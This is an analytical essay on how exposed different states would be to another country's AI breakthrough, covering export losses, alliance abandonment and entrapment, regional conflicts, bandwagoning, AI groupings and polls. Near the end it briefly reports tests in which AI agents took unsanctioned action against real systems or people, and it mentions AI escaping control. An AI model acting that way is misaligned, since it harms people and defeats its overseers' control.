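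The states with the most to lose are those that earn much of their income from office work for foreign clients. The Philippine outsourcing industry earned about $38 billion in 2024, or roughly 8% of GDP, and employed about 1.8 million people, according to its trade association. India's technology industry association put the country's exports of software and related services at about $224 billion in the year to March 2025, or nearly 6% of GDP. If AI halved these earnings, the direct loss would be about 4% of GDP in the Philippines and 3% in India, before displaced workers found other jobs. Garment exporters such as Bangladesh are safer for now, because replacing their workers would require robots that are both capable and cheap.

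An IMF working paper by Alonso and colleagues, *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), models how such losses could spread through a whole economy. In the model, robots, defined to include AI, become better at replacing labour. Rich countries use more robots because their wages are higher, so investment there becomes more profitable and capital leaves poorer countries, whose output falls temporarily. In a second version, robots replace only unskilled workers. The price of what poor countries sell then falls relative to the price of what they buy, and their GDP can decline permanently.

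Other estimates are less bleak. Cazzaniga and colleagues at the IMF estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in rich countries but only 26% in low-income ones, where more people farm or do manual work. In another IMF paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti and colleagues found that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. In that model, poor countries fall behind but still gain. The UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, warned in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that automation could erode the advantage of cheap labour, but also expected AI to create new industries.

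These are averages for large groups of countries, and they can hide a severe loss in one that specialises in a vulnerable service. They also depend on how exporters respond. India's Tata Consultancy Services is giving Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 of its employees and building products with it for clients. If lower prices bring in enough new business, such a company could grow while employing fewer people per contract. It would also become more dependent on an American supplier, and so more exposed to an order like the one in June.

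A small frontier premium protects India from a cut-off, because its companies can use a free model instead, but it also threatens India's export income, because those companies' clients can use a free model instead of hiring them. Stopping a leading American or Chinese project would therefore do little to protect that income if other developers' models were already good enough to do the work. India would need nearly every developer in the world to hold back, and its own hospitals, farms and factories would then have to do without the better AI.

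## Exposure through alliances and regional conflicts

An AI breakthrough can endanger a state that the leading country never attacks or cuts off. South Korea relies on American forces to deter North Korea, so Chinese AI that could defeat those forces would make South Korea less safe, whatever China wanted from South Korea itself. Pakistan would be less safe if the United States gave India AI that could find Pakistani missile launchers, even if the United States had no quarrel with Pakistan. A state's exposure therefore depends partly on who protects it, who its enemies are, and which of them the leading country helps.

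### Abandonment and entrapment

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, describes two fears allies have about each other. Abandonment means that an ally breaks its promise or fails to help when needed. Entrapment means that an ally drags a state into a conflict over interests the state doesn't share. Guarding against one makes the other more likely. A state that backs its ally firmly is less likely to lose it, but the ally may become more reckless because it counts on that support. Before 1914, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw that Britain's ties with France and Russia were frightening Germany. He did little to reassure the Germans because he feared France and Russia would desert Britain if he tried.

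The ally that depends less on the other has less to fear from abandonment. Snyder points out that a strong ally can still depend on a weak one indirectly. The United States didn't need Belgium's or West Germany's help to defend its own territory, but it did need to keep their land and industry out of Soviet control, which made its promise to defend them more believable.

A decisive advantage would change both the need and the cost of acting on it. Let v be what an ally is worth to its protector for its own sake, s the value of keeping it out of a rival's hands, and c the expected cost of defending it. The protector has reason to fight if

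v + s > c

The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | v | s | c | Reason to defend the ally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 10 | 40 | 30 | Yes, 50 against 30 |
| Protector has a decisive advantage | 10 | 0 | 5 | Yes, 10 against 5 |
| Protector's rival has one | 10 | 60 | 200 | No, 70 against 200 |

### Allies of the leader

With a decisive advantage, the leader no longer has to worry about what its rival might gain by taking over an ally, so s falls to zero. Defending the ally also now costs little. The leader may therefore keep protecting the ally, but only if it values the ally for its own sake. If that value, v, were 2 instead of 10, the leader would have no reason to defend the ally even at a cost of 5.

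The ally would also lose most of its bargaining power, because its bases, troops and votes would be worth much less to the leader. Snyder notes that a vague promise gives a protector more leverage over its ally, while a firm one does more to deter an enemy. Protectors usually have to compromise. A leader whose enemies already feared it could keep its promises vague to extract concessions on trade or territory.

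Entrapment is a greater danger before the breakthrough than after it. A rival that feared falling behind for good might attack the leader's project or the forces protecting it, some of which would be on allies' territory. Iran would find it very hard to hit a data centre in Texas, but could more easily hit one in the United Arab Emirates, just across the Gulf. An ally could therefore be attacked over a project it didn't control, and its risk would still depend on its distance from the rival.

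Allies of the state leading in AI have little reason to make sacrifices to stop its project unless they fear an accident or a change in its intentions. They have more reason to make concessions in return for firm guarantees, and to do so early, while the leading state still needs its allies.

### Allies of the leader's rival

A protector that has fallen far behind may want to defend its allies more than ever and still be unable to. In the table, s rises to 60 because each further gain would make the leader harder to resist, but the cost of war rises much more. Once other governments knew that the protector would lose, they could press its allies harder in ordinary disputes, even if the leader never attacked anyone.

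Doubts about a protector already affect policy. Panda, Narang and Vaddi (2025), in *Nuclear Proliferation Will Haunt ‘America First’*, note that Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk and both major South Korean parties openly raised the possibility that their countries might need nuclear weapons. They attribute this to President Trump's remarks that allies could no longer count on the United States. These governments doubted American willingness to protect them, which a later president could restore more easily than a lost technological lead. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that if AI systems come to improve themselves rapidly, countries that are behind may never catch up.

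Nuclear weapons would help an abandoned ally only if the state leading in AI could not destroy or intercept them. A small new arsenal would be among the easiest to disarm, so the allies most afraid of a breakthrough might build one too late for it to replace their protector's guarantee.

Allies of the leading state's rival have strong reasons to help stop the leading state's AI project, or to help their protector keep up by supplying chips, money and engineers. But they may not keep offering more help as the danger grows. If they concluded that their protector had already lost, they would expect more help to be wasted and to risk angering the winner. Some would then make terms with the leading state instead, much as Kekkonen argued that Finland should do with the Soviet Union.

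### How distance returns

The leader's AI can reach any country, but a neighbour's artillery, drones and soldiers can only reach places nearby. If the leader equips one side in a local conflict, distance matters again because the side using the equipment is close to its opponent.

The earlier formula, T = M / d^a, shows the effect. Suppose a country has a military power of 50 and the leader's AI doubles it to 100. Let a be 1 and measure distance in thousands of kilometres. The threat to a state 500 kilometres from that country rises from 100 to 200, while the threat to a state 5,000 kilometres away rises from 10 to 20. The increase is ten times as large for the nearer state, even if the leader is equally far from both.

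A state that leads in AI can endanger another state without being hostile to it. It might arm that state's neighbour to weaken its own main rival, win a base or sell a product. Cyber conflict followed existing local disputes even though the weapons could reach anywhere, and an AI breakthrough that strengthened one side in such a dispute could do damage in the same places.

The leader could provide this help by handing over an AI system, at the risk that the recipient would leak it or use it for some other war. Or it could keep the system at home and send only the results, such as the location of a radar or a list of likely targets. Sending only the results is safer for the leader and easier to stop. It also gives the leader a way to restrain the state it is helping. Snyder describes such restraint as the equivalent, among allies, of deterring an enemy.

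### What outside powers supplied in recent wars

The United States used intelligence in this way in March 2025. After an angry meeting between Trump and President Zelensky, Washington suspended military aid to Ukraine and then intelligence sharing, which the CIA director confirmed on 5 March. The satellite company Maxar said the US government had also suspended Ukrainian accounts in a programme that provided commercial images. Washington restored its help on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted a US proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

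During those days, Russian forces were retaking most of the land Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. The loss of American intelligence probably made Ukraine's defence harder, but the Russian advance was already under way, so it is unclear from the timing how much difference the loss made. France said it was still sharing its own intelligence, which could replace only part of what the Americans supplied.

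AI's part in the episode is unclear. The New York Times reported in 2024 that American officers had used Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that picks out possible targets in images and other data, to help Ukraine earlier in the war. But no public evidence shows how much of the intelligence suspended in March came from AI, or whether Ukraine's own AI tools stopped working. The case is good evidence that a distant protector can withdraw battlefield help within days and use the withdrawal to bargain, but it provides little evidence about the value of AI.

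China was the outside power when India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Pakistan flew Chinese J-10C fighters, and American officials told Reuters that they had shot down at least two Indian jets. In July the deputy chief of India's army, Rahul Singh, said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the fighting. Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, denied that Pakistan had received outside help.

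Pakistan's use of Chinese aircraft is well documented, but the claim that China gave it live intelligence comes mostly from Indian officials, who had a reason to blame a stronger enemy for their losses. Nobody has shown publicly that Chinese AI chose targets or guided Pakistani decisions. The best-known allegation about Chinese AI concerns propaganda. Citing French intelligence, an American congressional commission reported that China used fake accounts to spread AI-generated pictures of supposed wreckage to discourage sales of the French Rafale fighter.

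In a third case, a company withheld services that clearly included AI itself. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some cloud storage and AI services, after the Guardian and its partners reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's servers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel, and the unit reportedly planned to move to another supplier, so the decision probably had little effect on the war. But it shows that whoever runs an AI service can choose which military uses of it to support.

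A distant power has also used AI in its own war. Segal reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran while the Pentagon was in a dispute with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The United States relaxed its limits on AI chip sales to the United Arab Emirates after Emirati support in that conflict, according to a headline listed with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. If it relaxed the limits because of that support, an AI leader rewarded a country near its enemy for taking its side.

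None of these cases involved an AI breakthrough. The fighting depended mostly on conventional weapons, satellites and trained crews, and both sides usually had access to some AI. The cases are better evidence about how outside powers behave than about what a neighbour could do with much better AI.

If the country leading in AI helps a state's local enemy, that state may not need to stop the leader's AI project. It could offer the leader something to end that help, or seek equal help from the leader's rival. Either would usually be far easier than sabotaging a superpower's data centres.

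### States with no security tie

Indonesia has no defence treaty with the United States or China, so it has no protection from either to lose, and neither can call on it to join a war. But no great power has promised to help Indonesia if China uses an AI breakthrough to press its claims in waters near the Natuna islands.

A state without ties to either AI power can gain from the competition between them. Indonesia is a founding member of a new Chinese-led AI organisation, and an American plan to speed up shipments of chips and minerals lists it as a possible later participant. If one power gained a decisive advantage, this competition would end, because the leader would no longer have to offer more than its rival to win other states' cooperation. Until then, a state without ties has more reason to exchange its cooperation for benefits than to spend resources on stopping either power's AI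 project.

### How groupings sort states by AI alignment

Pax Silica, the American-led grouping, began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. India joined in February. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan among the countries that joined alongside the European Union in June.

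The Pax Silica declaration isn't binding. According to Focus Taiwan (2026), it commits members to reducing excessive dependencies, including on China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers call Pax Silica a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain, but Carnegie sees it as an effort to promote American AI technology. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but acknowledges that it has produced few tangible results and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

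On 15 November 2026, a smaller group went further: the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets up working groups on subjects such as supply chains and technology security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The State Department had earlier announced plans to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that the department had spent.

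China's counterpart is the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Iran and Vietnam were among five countries that signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

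By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO's stated aims are to promote international cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, with an emphasis on helping developing countries build their own capacity. It focuses more on governance and assistance than on supply chains, so a government could join both groupings without contradiction.

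Neither grouping is a military alliance, and membership does not reliably show who would protect whom. Kazakhstan, which has a defence treaty with Russia, belongs to both. Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica but has not signed the declaration, although the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* calls Taiwan perhaps the most indispensable partner.

An American rule of January 2025 would have created three tiers of access to AI chips, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, but the Trump administration withdrew it. South Korea and Taiwan were in the top tier, while Brazil and Pakistan were in the middle tier, along with Poland and the Baltic states, which are NATO allies. The United States did not simply follow its treaties when it ranked countries by how far it trusted them with AI.

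### Four countries and two possible leaders

Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil would each face different dangers from an American breakthrough than from a Chinese one. The ratings below are judgements about selective harm, not loss of control, and assume that current alignments last.

| State | Exposure to an American breakthrough | Exposure to a Chinese breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | High beforehand, probably low afterwards | Very high |
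| South Korea | Low to moderate | High |
| Pakistan | Moderate, or high if Washington equips India | Low, with a probable net gain |
| Brazil | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. If China gained a decisive advantage in AI, American help could become ineffective or bring losses too great for Washington to accept, leaving Taiwan alone with an enemy about 130 kilometres away. An American advantage could make an invasion hopeless. But American law requires the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons but not to fight for it, so Washington could keep its promise vague and demand more in return. If AI also helped the United States make advanced chips at home, Taiwan would lose much of its importance. The most dangerous time might be just before an American breakthrough, when China could decide that it had to act before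 it lost the chance.

The United States has a defence treaty with South Korea and keeps about 28,500 troops there. An American breakthrough would strengthen that protection against North Korea, though South Korea might have to join a conflict over Taiwan or pay more for American help. A Chinese breakthrough would weaken the United States and strengthen China, which is North Korea's only treaty ally apart from Russia. China doesn't claim South Korean territory and may not want a bolder North Korea, so South Korea would be in less danger than Taiwan. But American support would be less certain, and North Korea is only about 50 kilometres from Seoul.

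**Pakistan.** China supplied about four fifths of Pakistan's imported weapons in the five years to 2024. TRT World's *Pakistan endorses China's global AI governance initiative during Sharif's Beijing visit* (2026) reports that Pakistan endorsed WAICO in May 2026, during a visit that also covered cooperation in AI and security. A Chinese breakthrough would therefore probably help Pakistan against India, but it would also make Pakistan more dependent on China. An American breakthrough would be most dangerous to Pakistan if Washington gave India the means to find Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Washington might not do so, because the United States also has long-standing ties with Pakistan's army, and India's membership of Pax Silica doesn't entitle it to American military AI.

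**Brazil.** Brazil has no hostile neighbour ready to use either leader's AI against it, and it works with both sides. It is a founder of WAICO and joined the G7 summit's discussions in June as a partner, according to Tanner and colleagues. Its main exposure is to pressure from the leader itself. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, and in January 2026 American forces seized the president of neighbouring Venezuela. China is Brazil's largest trading partner and could also apply economic pressure. Brazil would therefore have reason to worry about either leader, though which one it was would matter less to Brazil than to the other three.

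Much of the exposure of Taiwan, South Korea and Pakistan depends on how a breakthrough would change what a nearby enemy could do. Ranking these three states and Brazil by their distance from the leader would give the wrong order of exposure. Pakistan is the only one of the four with a land border with China, yet it is the most likely to gain from a Chinese breakthrough. It could also lose more than Brazil from an American one, although Brazil's capital is by far the closest of the four to Washington.

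### Whether this is only "perceived intentions"

Walt could object that alliances add nothing to his theory because they only reflect how states perceive each other's intentions. On this view, Taiwan fears a Chinese breakthrough because of what it thinks China intends, and Japan doesn't fear an American one because it trusts the United States.

Taiwan's exposure depends largely on China's intentions towards it. This is less true of South Korea, because a Chinese breakthrough would weaken its American protection against North Korea even if China's intentions towards South Korea stayed the same. Chile also has a defence treaty with the United States but has no comparable enemy nearby, so South Korea would lose more even if China were equally indifferent to both countries.

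The leader in AI can also harm a state without having any particular intentions towards it. The United States might help India in order to contain China, without considering how this would affect Pakistan. Abandonment often involves no hostility either, because a protector may stop caring about an ally it no longer needs.

Walt could reply that Pakistan and South Korea fear their neighbours, whose nearness, weapons and intentions his balance-of-threat theory already takes into account. His research supports this reply, since it found that states in the Middle East usually chose allies with regional enemies in mind, even when the ally was a superpower. The theory can therefore explain how Pakistan would respond to a better-armed India, but it also needs a way to predict which neighbours a distant breakthrough would strengthen and which protectors it would weaken.

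Treaties, bases and arms sales give some indication of a state's exposure, and observers can see them before a breakthrough happens. They are imperfect evidence because a supporter can suspend its help, as Ukraine's main supplier of intelligence did in the middle of a war. But observers can use them to identify which states have an enemy nearby and depend on outside help to resist it, which they could not learn from a leader's intentions towards those states.

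## States that see little threat or expect to gain

Many states have no hostile neighbour that a distant breakthrough would strengthen and no protector that it would weaken. Some could expect to benefit from the breakthrough. These states' exposure may therefore be close to zero or even negative, which would give their governments little reason to make sacrifices to stop the leader's project.

### Aligning for gain

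Walt's finding that states mostly balance against threats may not apply to states that see little threat or expect to gain. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Randall Schweller objects that every state Walt studied faced a serious external threat. Walt counted how often threatened states resisted and how often they gave in, but left out states that felt safe and joined the stronger side because they wanted something. Schweller thinks states do this often. He argues that states balance to avoid losses, even though it takes considerable sacrifice, and usually bandwagon to make gains, which rarely takes much.

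Napoleon attracted followers by offering them territory. In 1806 he enlarged Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg at the expense of the tiny German states around them, and they joined him willingly. A year later, after defeating the Russian army, he offered Tsar Alexander I control over Finland in return for joining the embargo against Britain. The prospect of gain also helps explain why England joined the attack on the Dutch Republic in 1672. England and the Dutch Republic were naval rivals, but Louis XIV had also promised Charles II £225,000 a year and a share of the territory.

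Some states follow a rising power because they think it represents the future. Schweller claims that the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, won over more countries than Soviet military pressure ever could. But he makes the claim in a single sentence and names no countries. An AI breakthrough could impress foreign governments in the same way and, unlike Sputnik, might also give them something they could use.

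Schweller compares what a state would sacrifice to get more of what it wants (x) with what it would sacrifice to keep what it has (y). If x − y is negative, as when x = 10 and y = 50, the state is fairly satisfied and inclined to defend the existing order. If it is positive, as when x = 30 and y = 10, the state is dissatisfied and more likely to join a power that promises change.

The score alone doesn't show how much a state would sacrifice to resist a threat. A state with x = 95 and y = 98 scores −3, and so does a state with x = 2 and y = 5, but the second would sacrifice almost nothing to defend what it has or to gain more. Schweller calls such states lambs. They may appease the stronger side, or stay out of the conflict and hope the aggressor is exhausted or satisfied before it reaches them. A lamb that stays silent about an AI breakthrough may therefore be frightened rather than unconcerned.

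Some evidence supports Walt, who found that economic and military aid had relatively little effect on which superpower Middle Eastern states supported during the Cold War. But both superpowers offered aid, so a state could usually get some from the one it already preferred. If only one country had the best AI, other states would have to deal with that country to get it.

### Why a state might not object

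A state may have no dispute with the country leading in AI. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries. In Kenya, 63% had a favourable view of the United States and 76% of China. In Nigeria, the figures were 63% and 78%. A Kenyan or Nigerian government that shared these views would not expect either country to use an AI breakthrough against it.

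Another possible reason is that the state expects cheap AI, investment or better medicine. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, roughly 95% of them in Africa, so a breakthrough that led to a cheap and highly effective vaccine would save far more lives in Nigeria than in the country that invented it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that much national AI policy aims to secure a fair share of the benefits through computing power, skills and software in local languages, and that for many governments this is more pressing than the risks.

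Governments may also be glad to see a nearer rival or an old hegemon weakened. In 1940 the British ambassador urged Stalin to help restore the balance of power in Europe against Germany. Stalin refused, saying the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany. American power causes some resentment of this kind today. In the 17 middle-income countries where Pew asked, a median of 75% of people said the United States interfered in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, and 45% said the same of China. Some of these countries might welcome a Chinese lead without wanting anything else from China.

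Finally, a small state may believe that its position will be much the same whoever wins. When Austria and France fought over Italy at the start of the War of the Spanish Succession, the Italians had no great love for either dynasty and mainly wanted to be on the winning side. A country that buys its software from California might likewise expect to have just as little say over the terms if it bought from Shenzhen instead.

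This belief overlooks what a small state such as Indonesia would lose if a decisive advantage ended the competition between the two AI powers.

### What governments have done

The Gulf monarchies are the clearest case of states investing in another country's lead. During a visit by President Trump in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42, an Emirati company, is building the first gigawatt for the American companies OpenAI and Oracle to operate. MGX, a fund backed by the Abu Dhabi state, has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. If either developer made a breakthrough, a Gulf government would own a small share of that company.

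Besides profit, the Emirates and Qatar want American protection against Iran, which is just across the Gulf, so Walt could describe the same deals as balancing against a nearby threat. The Emirates has also kept some independence from its American suppliers. G42 agreed to phase out Chinese hardware to get American chips, but in September 2025 it and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

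India deals with both the United States and China despite a serious dispute with China. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other on their disputed border in 2020, and India then banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps. It has since joined Pax Silica, and in October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion investment in data centres and other AI infrastructure in the state of Andhra Pradesh. But in January 2025 India's technology minister said the country would host the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on Indian servers.

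India's willingness to use a free Chinese model such as DeepSeek's is poor evidence that it would tolerate a Chinese AI breakthrough. DeepSeek's models are open, so India can run them without Chinese permission, but a breakthrough might help China on the border.

Poorer countries use Chinese open models heavily. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek usage was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI built a model for Ugandan languages on Alibaba's Qwen. Price is an obvious explanation, since developers can adapt Qwen without paying a licence fee. Such choices don't commit Uganda to supporting China, and Ugandans could switch to an American open model if a better one appeared.

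All these deals involve AI that several companies can supply. They are good evidence that governments want AI and will take it from more than one source, but weaker evidence of how those governments would react if one country moved far ahead.

### Which countries people fear

Polls on foreign threats give some idea of whether people still fear their neighbours most. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Consider the U.S. an Important Ally* (2025) reports a survey that asked people in 25 countries which country posed the greatest threat to their own. Some of the answers were:

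| Country surveyed | Greatest threat | Share naming it | Location of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Turkey | 74% | Neighbour |
| Mexico | United States | 68% | Neighbour |
| Turkey | Israel | 43% | Same region, no shared border |
| India | Pakistan | 41% | Neighbour |
| South Korea | North Korea | 40% | Neighbour |
| South Africa | United States | 35% | Another continent |
| Kenya | Somalia | 25% | Neighbour |
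| Kenya | United States | 23% | Another continent |
| Nigeria | No country | 25% | None |

Geography still matters a good deal. In Poland and Sweden, at least three quarters of adults named Russia as a threat. But about half of Australians and Japanese named China, although Australia is thousands of kilometres farther from China than Japan is. The United States was also among the most common answers in Europe, and in Spain it tied with Russia for first place.

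Much of the difference depends on the kind of harm people have in mind. Those who named the United States as a threat mostly saw it as an economic one, including majorities of those who named it in Kenya, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. Those who named Russia mostly saw it as a threat to national security. People seem to associate military threats with nearby countries more than they do economic threats. An AI breakthrough that did damage through markets might cause fear in much the same places as American economic power does now.

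The survey took place in early 2025, when Trump was threatening tariffs on many countries, so some of this fear may have been temporary. Opinion can change quickly without any change in distance. Fewer than 10% of Britons considered Russia a significant threat in 2007, but 49% named it in 2025.

Views of China in 2026 were more closely related to disputes with it than to distance from it. Only six of the 36 publics that Schulman and colleagues describe preferred the United States to China, and four of those were in Asia: India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. The first three have territorial disputes with China. Pakistan, like India, borders China, but 90% of Pakistanis viewed China favourably and only 15% viewed the United States favourably. Canadians and Mexicans preferred China to the neighbouring United States.

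### Attitudes to AI

People are most enthusiastic about AI in many of the places with the least control over its development. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI products, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Across all the countries, nearly as many people said they were excited as said they were nervous, and many said they were both.

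Gallup and Pew surveys from September 2026 each covered 37 countries. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the countries Gallup surveyed. Diego-Rosell (2026) adds in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that worry was high in Western countries. In the Pew survey, more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them, Lippert (2026) reports in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. Pew also found concern especially widespread in high-income countries. The two surveys' results are compatible because the questions were different, and a person can enjoy using a chatbot while expecting it to put people out of work.

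People who like AI do not necessarily trust the countries that make it. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that, across 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 27% trusted China, and 53% trusted the European Union, which has no frontier developer. The Next Web reports that people in a 2026 poll by the research firm Public First rated China ahead in AI capability but were divided over whether to trust it.

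These polls are evidence that a government in Asia or Latin America would face little public pressure to resist AI itself. They don't show whether it would resist a particular leading country, because none of them measured how people would feel if another country gained a large and lasting lead.

Government policy often differs from public opinion, so a friendly public does not always mean an unconcerned government. In Singapore, 73% of people viewed China favourably, compared with 34% for the United States, yet Singapore was a founding signatory of the American-led Pax Silica. Australia and the Netherlands also belong to it, although their publics prefer China too, by smaller margins. Kenyans and Nigerians think well of both AI powers, but Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers among the 20 jurisdictions they studied.

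### Whether indifference is a mistake

A state that welcomes a breakthrough because of its benefits is betting that the benefits will last. Suppose a country reorganises its hospitals and offices around the leader's AI. It gains 20 if its access continues and loses 30 if the leader later cuts it off. If p is the chance of continued access, its expected gain is

20p − 30(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 60%. If the country kept an open model ready as a substitute, and this reduced the loss to 5, the bet would pay off whenever p was above 20%. This is a good reason for the Emirates and India to keep using Chinese open models while accepting American investment. But the larger frontier premium after a breakthrough would make the substitute worth less.

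States that bandwagoned for profit often lost what they had gained. Venice helped the French king invade Italy around 1500 in return for territory in Lombardy. In 1508 France joined Spain and Austria to divide Venice's lands. The Soviet Union gained territory through Stalin's pact with Hitler, but Germany invaded less than two years later. Napoleon attacked his allies too, and Schweller thinks the coalition that defeated him would never have formed if he had left them alone.

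Bavaria did much better. It changed sides in 1813, when Napoleon was losing, and ended the wars much larger than it began them. But it could do this only because there was a coalition capable of winning that it could join. If an AI leader had a decisive advantage, a state that regretted supporting it would have no such coalition to join.

A government may also fail to notice the danger in time. A country can become dependent on foreign AI through thousands of ordinary purchases, which are easier to miss than troops on a border. Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt compare the United States and China to empires in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). They argue that the two countries can make every state that wants advanced AI dependent on them without coercing anyone or building an alliance. The comparison is imperfect because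 an empire's subjects usually could not choose another supplier, but this kind of dependence could still expose a state that has no enemies.

Good relations with the leading AI state do not protect a country from shared harm, such as damage by an AI system that has escaped control. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during its tests.

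Poorer states can reasonably reply that they face nearer and more certain dangers. Suppose Kenya has $10 million to spend. If mosquito nets save a life for roughly every $5,000, which is close to common estimates, the money would save about 2,000 people. Kenya has about 55 million people, so spending the money on AI safety would save as many Kenyans on average only if it reduced the chance of an AI disaster that killed all of them by about 1 in 27,500. A country with a large AI industry might be able to achieve a reduction that small. But Kenya can't inspect an American or Chinese laboratory or order it to stop, and nobody knows whether its $10 million would change the risk at all.

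The calculation counts only Kenyan lives. People elsewhere would also benefit from a safer AI system, so the spending might be worthwhile for the world even if it was a poor choice for Kenya. The calculation also leaves out measures that cost little, such as supporting an international agreement or requiring AI companies to report accidents. Kenya could reasonably refuse to pay much to prevent a breakthrough and still want the countries pursuing one to take more care.

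Some states that appear indifferent may only lack a way to object. Vashistha, a Cornell computer scientist, argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) reports the essay's figures that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026 and China 10%, leaving 18% for everyone else. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that countries without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruption but capture few of its gains.

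Poorer countries have also had little part in some negotiations over AI rules. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI, but none was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich. China's WAICO gives poorer countries a place in another organisation, but that doesn't let them decide what a Chinese or American developer builds.

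## Estimating exposure without distance, and what it implies for who would pay

Balance-of-threat theory could use distance to rank states simply, because a formula such as T = M / d^a needs only one number for each state. Without distance, the ranking has to combine several losses and gains.

A rough estimate adds up the losses and subtracts the gains:

X = D + A + R + C − G

X is a state's exposure. D is the loss from economic and technological dependence, including lost export income. A is the loss from changes in its alliances, such as a protector that can no longer help. R is the loss from a regional conflict in which the leader's AI strengthens the other side. C is the loss from shared harm, and G is everything the state gains. Every term is a percentage of one year's GDP, averaged over what might happen after a breakthrough, so a 10% chance of losing half a year's GDP counts as 5%.

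A state's willingness to pay for stopping the breakthrough is then

W = X × GDP × Δp

where Δp is how much the payment would cut the probability of the breakthrough. This assumes that a government cares only about the average loss. A government that feared the worst case would pay more.

### Four invented states

Suppose an embargo or an act of sabotage would cut the chance of a breakthrough from 50% to 40%, so Δp is 0.1. The table applies the formula to four imaginary states. All the figures are invented and only illustrate how the terms combine.

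| State | GDP | D | A | R | C | G | X | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival great power | $20 trillion | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 20% | $400 billion |
| The rival's client | $0.5 trillion | 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 40% | $20 billion |
| Dependent ally of the leader | $4 trillion | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3% | $12 billion |
| Distant buyer | $4 trillion | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 | −2% | −$8 billion |

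The rival buys little from the leader but could lose allies and disputed territory. Its client is a small state that relies on the rival for protection against a neighbour, which the leader might arm. The ally uses the leader's AI throughout its economy, so it could gain a lot from that AI but would also lose a lot if the leader cut off access. The buyer has no quarrel with the other states and wants cheap AI.

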